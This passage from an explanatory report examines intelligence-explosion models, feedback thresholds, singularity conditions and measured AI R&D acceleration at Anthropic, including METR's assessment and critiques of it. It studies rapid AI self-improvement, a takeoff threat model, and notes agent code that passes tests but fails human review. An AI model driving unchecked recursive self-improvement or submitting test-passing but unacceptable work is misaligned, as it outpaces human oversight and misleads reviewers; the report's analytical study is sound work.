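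The model also leaves out two things that could change the answer in opposite directions. It doesn't include compute for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion. It also treats AI that is better than any person at choosing research directions as only more efficient at that task, so it misses explosions driven by superhuman research taste.

### Why the estimates differ

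A product of 0.56 can be consistent with a model in which both returns exceed 1, because the two calculations are about different times. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been recently, while Tadepalli works out whether acceleration would eventually sustain itself if AI's abilities and efficiency kept responding to research as they have in the past.

The two agree closely on the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, and Tadepalli's efficiency returns of 1.07 come from a similar comparison of growth in efficiency with growth in inputs. They differ mainly in how much a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 0.56 per cent, because research still depends heavily on people and experiments. In Tadepalli's long run, AI does almost all the work, so a 1 per cent gain in AI labour adds almost 1 per cent to research,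 provided capability keeps up.

His model can also start with a weak feedback loop. If AI supplies half of the research labour and can do enough tasks for all of its labour to be used, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises total labour by only 0.5 per cent. Multiplying 0.5 by returns of 1.07 gives about 0.53, close to the estimate of 0.56. With those returns, acceleration would become self-sustaining only when AI supplied about 93 per cent of the labour. AI research could therefore be below the threshold now and still be on a path to cross it.

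Cunningham and colleagues' method needs few assumptions about how research works, but it depends on an uplift that nobody has measured well. Tadepalli's method can use years of data on algorithms and time horizons, but it assumes that the same relationships will hold when AI does nearly everything. Better data would help both. Cunningham and colleagues particularly want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and the different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

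### The threshold that remains

In all of these models, progress can accelerate before AI reaches human level or automates all research, but feedback still has to pass a threshold. The models by Burtsev and by Cunningham and colleagues each have one number that must exceed 1, and Tadepalli's has two.

A feedback threshold can't be converted into a test score that applies everywhere. Suppose two companies use the same AI model and have returns to research of 1, and one point on the index is worth 35 per cent more copies. If one company spends 20 per cent of its research budget on running AI and the other spends 60 per cent, the product is 0.39 for the first and 1.17 for the second. A test of the model would give the same result at both companies, though only the second is above the threshold.

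Capability still matters, because more capable AI can take over more tasks and is worth spending more on. If x rises as AI improves, a company may cross the feedback threshold at some score on the index, or it may never cross. Any such score would depend on the company's compute, its staff, how quickly it puts improvements to use and how fast it is running out of ideas.

Growth doesn't have to change abruptly when p passes 1. If algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 100 per cent a year, it reaches 2.65 after one year when p is 0.95 and 2.79 when p is 1.05. That difference is too small to detect reliably with existing measurements. If p stays constant, the figures after five years are 87 and 315.

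## Why accelerating progress need not be an explosion

If A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 100 per cent a year, the equation dA/dt = kA^p takes it to infinity after 20 years when p is 1.05. When p is 0.95, A is only about a million by then and never becomes infinite. Ord argues that this sharp border at p = 1 between ordinary progress and an explosion comes from the equation researchers chose, and that a real feedback loop could accelerate for a long time without heading for infinity.

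The word "explosion" obscures this difference because researchers use it in different senses. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time (singular growth), while Chan and colleagues use it for speed-ups that sustain and compound one another. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Singular growth still matters because a model that has it predicts an enormous amount of progress just before a particular date, even if something stops the real process before then.

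### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

When the exponent p is above 1, each doubling of A takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, so A reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec (2003) found in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that moving the exponent closer to 1 delays this singularity but never removes it.

Ord replaces the power of A with a different function:

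dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A. It rises without limit as A grows, so growth is super-exponential. But each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas it would multiply the rate by a fixed factor if the rate were a power of A. The time per doubling therefore shrinks roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these fractions has no limit, so A never reaches infinity in a finite time.

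The table compares this kind of growth with more familiar kinds. It uses Moravec's version, A(1 + log A), with natural logarithms, so that every column can start at 1 and initially grow at 100 per cent a year.

| Year | dA/dt = A | dA/dt = A(1 + log A) | dA/dt = A^1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 595 | 13 |
| 3 | 20 | 190 million | 98 |
| 4 | 55 | 2 × 10^23 | 3,125 |
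| 5 | 148 | 10^64 | Infinite |

The middle column never reaches infinity, but it is far ahead of the singular column for almost all of the five years. The singular column overtakes it only in the last thousandth of a second. So growth without a singularity can be faster than growth with one, at least over any range of A we are likely to care about.

We can test whether another function gives singular growth by adding up the time each small gain in A takes as A goes to infinity. The time for each gain is its size divided by the speed of progress at that point. If dA/dt = f(A), the total time is the integral of 1/f(A), and growth is singular if that integral is finite and f(A) always stays above zero. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

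A log A only just fails the condition, since squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back. Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slightly as the population grows, in proportion to log A. Duplicated work or ideas getting harder to find could easily upset this balance, and he says the possibility would be little more than a footnote if the loop ran continuously. His stronger argument starts from the fact that the loop does not run continuously.

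### Rounds take time

Ord calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one round its generation time. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the sound has to cross the room before it can be amplified again. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long. AI research also improves in steps, but they can last months or years.

He illustrates its importance with an idea from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI systems running on them do all the research that makes them faster. The AI researchers think twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes half as long. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total, as in the earlier test of Bostrom's equation.

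The table compares this with two cases in which rounds can't keep getting shorter.

| Years | Every round takes 2 years | Each round takes half as long as the last | Rounds halve until they take 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | – | 512 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 8,192 |

If each doubling takes at least three months, speed is 32 times its starting level after four years and then grows 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

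Ord proves a general result for loops like these. If Tₙ is how long round n takes and ΔAₙ is how much it adds to A, growth is singular exactly when both of these are true:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

If the times the rounds take have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite total. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. But if the times have a finite sum and the gains don't, all the rounds finish by some date, and A passes every level before then.

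Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If every round adds just one point to A but takes half as long as the last, growth is singular. If every round multiplies A by a million but the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, growth is not singular. Singular growth therefore depends mainly on how quickly the rounds shorten, and hardly at all on how much each one raises A.

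Doubling time is a poor guide here because it depends on both how long each round takes and how much A grows in it. Suppose every round takes a year, and A grows 2-fold in the first, 4-fold in the second and 16-fold in the third. The average time per doubling falls from 12 months to 6 to 3, which looks like Solomonoff's example, but after three years only three rounds have happened and A is 128 times its starting level.

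#### The older models

Solomonoff's own figures were less abrupt than the two-year example. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two years once AI had matched the whole community of computer scientists. It also included spending on AI. If a year's spending at the starting price bought as much research capacity as the human community had, his equations reached infinity in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending they took 11 years, and with a hundredth they took 21.5 years, less than five times as long as with the full amount.

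Solomonoff didn't expect growth to become infinite either. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he predicted only that AI's research capacity would grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. He was least confident that computing costs would keep falling steadily, because past declines had depended on new inventions such as the transistor.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how strongly knowledge has to improve computers for a singularity to appear. If computers produce the knowledge and total computing power rises in proportion to it, growth is exponential. If each computer's power and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total power rises with the square of knowledge, and growth is singular. In a mailing-list reply, Hal Finney (1999) objected that knowledge was unlikely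 to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating so many machines. Ord's separate objection would apply even if returns never diminished, because the machines would still need time to design and build their successors.

### How short a round could get

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already very short. An AI agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but this improves only a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains should soon run out unless the model improves too. A better way of training models takes months to produce results, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades.

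Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would delay an explosion if training runs could get shorter as software improved. In one of its simple simulations, software reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining, 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100 days. The simulations still reach infinity because they set no minimum time for an improvement to feed back into research. Ord rejects this assumption, though he has no measurement of the minimum.

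Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a fixed delay to Jones's equation. Today's research workforce then depends on the AI of some months ago, while ideas get harder to find with every new advance. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents a singularity. In their illustration, where r is about 1.39, software reaches infinity in about 17 months without a delay. With a three-month delay it never does, but the number of times it has doubled eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that pace, software that had improved a thousandfold would have improved a millionfold 6.4 months later, and a trillionfold 6.4 months after that.

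The delay therefore prevents progress from becoming infinite, but doesn't make it slow. The proof also applies only if every improvement has to wait. A real company runs many improvement loops at once, and the result might not hold if some of them produced gains almost immediately.

A minimum time per round caps the growth rate only if the gain per round is also limited. The minimum time alone therefore doesn't determine how fast a company's AI will improve, but it does rule out the most extreme growth curves.

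### The scale can change the shape

The shape of a curve also depends on what we measure. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, it grows exponentially, but its logarithm grows linearly. The same progress is a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each doubling of efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points.

Ord gives chess as an example. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, and each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, so their odds of beating a given opponent have grown roughly exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, and it isn't obvious which is more natural.

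Super-exponential growth can disappear in the same way. The logarithm of the A(1 + log A) column in the earlier table grows only exponentially. A singularity remains after this change of scale, because if A rises without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

But some measures can go to infinity when nothing remarkable has happened. Suppose an AI system's success rate on some type of task rises by one percentage point a month:

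| Month | Success rate | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 25 |
| 1 | 97% | 33 |
| 2 | 98% | 50 |
| 3 | 99% | 100 |
| 4 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column follows the equation dA/dt = kA^p with p equal to 2, so it reaches infinity in finite time. Yet the system has only become perfectly reliable at one type of task. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. The original equations for a black hole went to infinity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to show that this came from their choice of coordinates.

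The same problem affects METR's time horizon. It could go to infinity if AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if the AI still learned slowly from new examples or lacked creativity. Unlimited algorithmic efficiency might not produce all-round ability either, if developers had no good way to score AI's work in some fields.

It is hard to say that acceleration begins at a particular level of ability, because whether progress is accelerating depends on how we measure it. If efficiency doubles every year, the yearly gain keeps getting larger, but the percentage growth rate stays the same and the score on the index rises steadily. Progress has then always been accelerating by the first measure and never by the other two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the level of AI technology "has no natural units", and Burtsev likewise treats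 his capability scale as a local coordinate, not a universal measure of intelligence.

If AI gained one missing ability and research immediately became ten times as fast, the speed of progress would jump tenfold at that point on any smooth scale. So we could test Yudkowsky's "last gear" claim without agreeing on how to measure intelligence. We could test the claim that growth becomes super-exponential at human level only if its supporters also specified the scale. Ord's conditions for singular growth concern how generation times and gains change over the whole process, and they don't include a capability level.

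### Four phases

Most of the acceleration comes before full automation in the path that Ord considers plausible, which has four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, so each round gets shorter and the growth rate climbs.
3. Rounds get as short as they can, and growth settles at a much faster exponential rate.
4. AI approaches some ceiling, and progress slows and levels off.

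Growth is super-exponential only in the second phase. In the earlier example with a three-month minimum, the growth rate of speed rises from about 41 per cent a year to 16-fold a year, then stops rising even though AI is still far from its limits.

The third phase depends on each round multiplying A by the same factor. If each round only added the same amount, progress would become linear once the rounds stopped getting shorter. Ord finds a constant factor quite plausible, but he doesn't derive it from data. A constant factor would require the growing AI workforce to keep making up for ideas getting harder to find.

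How long that phase lasts depends on the ceiling. Perfect reasoning might be the final limit, but AI could stop improving much earlier because of its chips, its type of algorithm or a lack of data. Forethought's estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude covers only efficiency gains. If software improved 16-fold a year, it would take about 5 years to improve by 6 orders of magnitude and 13 years to improve by 16. Two explosions could end at very different levels, so we can't assume AI would be close to perfect when progress stopped.

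### What a measurement can tell us

Suppose an AI company finds that some measure of its models grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. This growth isn't singular, meaning it doesn't reach infinity in a finite time, because the growth rate rises by the same 10 percentage points each month. It still looks like the start of an explosion, and the measure would rise about 310-fold if the pattern continued for a year.

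Ord concludes that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we make strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. If p is 1.2 today but falls to 0.9 once A is 1,000 times larger and stays there, growth never becomes singular. Growth does eventually become singular if p starts at 0.9 and later rises to 1.2 for good. Extrapolating from today's value gives the wrong prediction in both cases. Real measurements are also noisy, and near the border between the two outcomes a small error can reverse the prediction.

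Li and colleagues show how hard it would be to detect acceleration even with perfect records. In their model, progress consists of separate improvements that arrive at random times. An ideal observer sees every improvement and knows exactly what steady and accelerating progress would look like. The table shows how long the observer needs to tell the two apart, with at most a 5 per cent chance of mistaking either one for the other, and how much time is then left before the singularity.

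| Effect of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average wait | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 times better | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 10 times better | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The dates are illustrations, not forecasts, and the model has no generation time. But the pattern makes sense because many small improvements provide more evidence than a few large ones, so acceleration is easier to notice early if progress is smooth. Anyone watching a real company would take longer to notice it, because they would also have to estimate what steady progress looks like.

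Cunningham and colleagues put more weight on local measurements. They agree that the feedback can weaken later, but write that "even locally self-sustaining acceleration would be notable". A simple calculation supports them. If A again starts with a growth rate of 100 per cent a year, it becomes 1,000 times larger in 14.9 years if p is 0.8, in 6.9 years if p is 1, and in 3.7 years if p is 1.2. By then, the growth rate has fallen to a quarter of its original level in the slowest case and risen to four times that level in the fastest. Even if p then fell below 1, the world would already have had to cope with the faster progress.

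A measured elasticity above 1 is poor evidence of a singularity, but it could be good evidence about the next few years, provided it holds over a large enough gain. Ord accepts it as some evidence for an explosion, but he would also want to know whether the elasticity is rising or falling and how far generation times can shrink. He suggests that companies report how long their rounds of training take, which should be easier to measure than intelligence.

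The elasticity still depends on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring algorithmic efficiency, where a doubling has a definite meaning.

### A steady tenfold speed-up

Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without an explosion. Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stays constant, so that a decade of progress at the human pace takes a year. If AI used to become twice as capable every year on some scale, it would now become 1,024 times as capable every year. Growth would still be exponential, so anyone looking for a rising growth rate after the initial change would not find one.

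This comparison uses the pace that people would have managed alone as its baseline, so it doesn't depend on how we measure capability. The ten years of progress could arrive without a singularity, continuing acceleration or a superhuman researcher.

A tenfold speed-up would also widen the gap between competitors, as in Cotra's example of a race between countries. Each new model might be a much larger step beyond the previous one, leaving fewer chances to learn from the failures of systems in between. Unless safety research and public decisions sped up too, AI would advance as much during a six-month safety review as it used to in five years.

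## What has been measured inside AI companies

Outsiders learn little about the pace of an AI company's research by testing the models it releases. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says that some observers took the growing use of AI in AI research as evidence that full automation was on its way, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Companies have since published much more about their own work. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Earlier evidence was about individual programmers rather than a whole company, and some of it suggested that AI slowed them down.

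### How much faster people work

In a 2025 trial, METR studied 16 experienced developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed real tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") reports that the developers expected AI to speed them up by 24 per cent, and afterwards still believed it had sped them up by 20 per cent. Their tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025).

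METR called this a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. It also ran an AI agent on a few of the same tasks and found that the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. This problem persisted in March 2026. METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes that recent agents wrote for a standard benchmark.

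The trial is too old to show how useful AI is now. Its finding about self-assessment still matters, because most later figures for individual productivity come from asking people. In METR's May 2026 survey, for example, technical workers reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In March 2026, the company polled 130 research staff about Claude Mythos Preview, and the median answer was a fourfold gain, the figure used in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. By October, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated a gain of around 12 times, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

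METR considers the October answers very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two reasons: staff put little effort into answering informal Slack polls, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

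We can measure the amount of code without asking anyone's opinion. The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

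In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), METR's Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold rise in code still implies a large gain for researchers. If coding used to take half of their time and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that the other work isn't such a strict limit. If research output is instead proportional to the square root of code times the square root of other work, eight times as much code raises output 2.8-fold. This assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code. One reader doubted that, because a team might test many more product ideas and find good ones no more often. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

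### What AI can finish alone

OpenAI has measured how often its models complete research tasks with no human help. Naam reports that from January to July 2026 the models completed 86 per cent of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They could complete tasks of roughly 15 minutes 80 per cent of the time, and July's results were similar to the whole period's.

The figures depend on which tasks researchers gave the models. If researchers mostly chose tasks that seemed suitable for AI, the models would be less successful at AI research as a whole.

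Longer tasks are much harder for an agent to finish, but a modest gain in reliability on each step would let it finish many more of them. Suppose a three-hour task consists of 12 steps and one failed step ruins it. An agent that succeeds 86 per cent of the time on each step completes only 16 per cent of such tasks. If its success rate on each step rose to about 94 per cent, it would complete half of them.

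Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement as well. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, shown how the session turned out, then judged whether Claude or the researcher had suggested the better step. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

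Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher could have done better. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. So the test shows that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know whether progress had sped up, how much AI had contributed, and whether anything would soon prevent further acceleration. According to METR's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute and headcount, and figures for spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic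 withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR based its main published estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this index, so a steeper line means the growth rate has risen. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Anthropic's scores had risen about as much in one year as in the previous two.

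Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the size of the acceleration depends on which models METR includes and how it analyses the scores.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Index scores including those models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
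| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

One caveat to the 1.4 is that, as METR acknowledges, Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow for reasons METR hasn't given enough weight. If Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals after that, its acceleration would overstate the industry's.

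METR gives other reasons it might be wrong. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so the acceleration may be smaller for messier work. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

The redactions make this hard to check. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose which of them depended on missing evidence. It also reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

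Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### Separating AI from chips and staff

Progress at an AI company can speed up because it trains with more compute, hires more researchers, runs more experiments or gets more help from AI. The public part of METR's reasoning is largely a process of elimination. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR is confident that faster compute growth wasn't the cause.

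METR had records of staff headcount and of who had contributed to which advances. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes the human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

METR would have found a clear acceleration surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute. It thought a faster pace would probably require a notable increase in some other input. AI labour is an obvious candidate, and staff reports in interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

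METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. The public can therefore follow the reasoning that rules out training compute as the explanation, but has to trust METR's judgement on the 80 per cent.

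Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the figure is too high because it leaves out the growth in compute for testing ideas. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to:

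(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles. Doubling labour alone would make progress 1.46 times as fast, and the extra compute provides the rest. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain. Multiplying that by METR's 80 per cent would give AI a 44 per cent share, and Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half.

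Part of this disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful, AI also indirectly caused the acceleration that came from that compute. But it still matters how much of the acceleration came from extra compute, because a software intelligence explosion would have to run on a fixed stock of chips.

### Why doubled progress takes much more than doubled labour

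Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Effective compute grows through both better software and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra growth has to come from software. If each normally contributes half, software has to progress three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.

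Researchers also need compute to find better software. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so the speed of software progress varies with the square root of each. With the same compute, tripling the speed of software progress requires nine times as much labour. The table gives the results for other weightings of labour and compute.

| Software's share of normal progress | Required speed of software progress | Required labour |
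|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times | 9 times |
| 67% | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 90% | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |

Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9 times when progress first doubles. After that, researchers use up the easier ideas faster, so they need more and more help to keep the same pace. If software normally improves 2.5-fold a year and has been improving at 2.5 times that pace for six months, it is about twice as efficient as it would have been at the normal pace. With β at 0.3, as in the earlier examples, the same effort now produces growth 19 per cent slower than before. To make up for this, labour has to rise from 6.3 to about 9.5 times its normal level.

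Cotra's own guess is about 10 times, though she says it could be much higher or lower. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they would get in one another's way.

Her figure is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported, but the match doesn't prove much because METR considers the staff polls weak evidence. The calculation also assumes that research compute has kept to its old trend. If compute has grown to twice that trend, making software progress 2.5 times as fast would initially take only about 3.1 times as much labour.

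Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, and finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in that assessment, which changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the assessment.

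### Naam's and Salvaggio's objections

Naam doubts that AI's feedback loop can sustain its own acceleration yet. He estimates, using a model of feedback with diminishing returns, that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. He expects AI to become increasingly autonomous in research, but thinks a runaway process would require accelerating returns, which he doubts AI will reach without a major conceptual breakthrough.

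Naam relies on OpenAI's internal data because he thinks benchmarks make AI research look too easy. Judging by its score on the Epoch index, GPT-5.6 Sol should complete METR coding tasks of around four hours 80 per cent of the time. Those tasks are 16 times as long as the research tasks that OpenAI's models completed at the same rate. For GPT-6 Astra, the equivalent figure is 11 hours, or 44 times as long. Naam accepts that the coding and research tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain.

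He also points to a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completes none autonomously. Both comparisons are good evidence that full automation is some way off. They are less useful for judging how strong the feedback is, because an assistant that often needs correcting can still save people a lot of time.

If METR is right about the doubling, Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 may be too low. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that if research became three times as productive over a gain of 16 index points, the loop strength would be about 0.45. The real figure would be lower if Anthropic's unreleased models have gained more than 16 points. Both estimates are below the threshold of 1.

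In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is more doubtful about the evidence itself. He notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful parts of the assessment shortly before a share offering that aimed to value the company at $1.4 trillion. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its technology is improving ever faster. He also says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors.

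METR does not accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. It reached its own conclusions, and Anthropic let it publish the main ones. But Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see, so METR's independence is not enough to dismiss Salvaggio's concern. An assessment of another company with fewer redactions would do more to address that concern.

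Salvaggio also objects to what the tests measure. Developers now train models on problems with automatically checkable answers, so scores on such problems should rise quickly, even if AI gets no better at choosing what to investigate. He cites a study in which researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished human papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents could set up the experiments, but they responded poorly to feedback and kept going when an approach had clearly failed.

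The lack of judgement is a serious problem for AI that works alone, but at Anthropic people can still supply it. METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding that the pace of progress has doubled, but it is a reason to doubt that the pace would hold if people stepped back.

### A sudden break or a gradual rise

METR found that research at Anthropic has already sped up, although AI cannot yet do all of it. This is evidence against the view that acceleration begins only at full automation, even if the true figure is closer to 1.3 than to 2. In its May review, METR had criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

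It is less clear whether the pace jumped or rose gradually. METR's main figure compares average progress before and after October 2025, and such a comparison can give the same answer in both cases:

| Half-year | Pace if it jumps | Pace if it rises gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The middle and last columns both average 1 over the first three half-years and 2 over the last two, but the acceleration has ended in the middle column and continues in the last.

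Mowshowitz says the newer unreleased models rule out a single step up in capabilities with Claude Mythos followed by improvement at the old rate, because they lie on a steeper line. The public models alone leave that possibility open. The unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more likely, but Anthropic finished training the latest three only between July and October 2026, so they provide little evidence about whether the pace is still rising.

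A combined measure can also accelerate when none of its parts do. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from company revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Total growth sped up because Anthropic's share of the total rose. An index that combines many tests could accelerate for a similar reason if AI improves much faster on some kinds of task than on others.

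The more detailed records suggest several small thresholds instead of one large one. Anthropic's code output began to rise when Claude could run code and rose faster when Claude could work alone for longer. As AI becomes reliable enough for one kind of work after another, these increases could add up to a fairly smooth acceleration of research overall.

This is close to what Christiano predicted. Yudkowsky thought AI that was mediocre at self-improvement might come only a month or an hour before AI that was great at it, but AI has now been noticeably helping to improve AI for much longer than that. His prediction of a sudden takeoff could still come true if AI gains some missing ability, such as good research judgement, all at once. The records so far don't show a jump of that size, but they can't rule one out at a level of ability that AI hasn't reached.

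Some people who expected gradual progress still underestimated its speed. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

Forecasters also disagree about whether AI is ahead of or behind AI 2027, which predicted that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and make software progress five times as fast. Mowshowitz puts the doubling at Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario. Naam thinks AI is well behind it. The scenario had AI succeeding at 11-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by July 2026, but OpenAI's models could then do only 15-minute research tasks that reliably. Mowshowitz is comparing the pace of research and Naam the length of tasks, so both could be right if AI can double the pace while people still have to step in every few minutes.

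## Thresholds in safety policies and proposed laws

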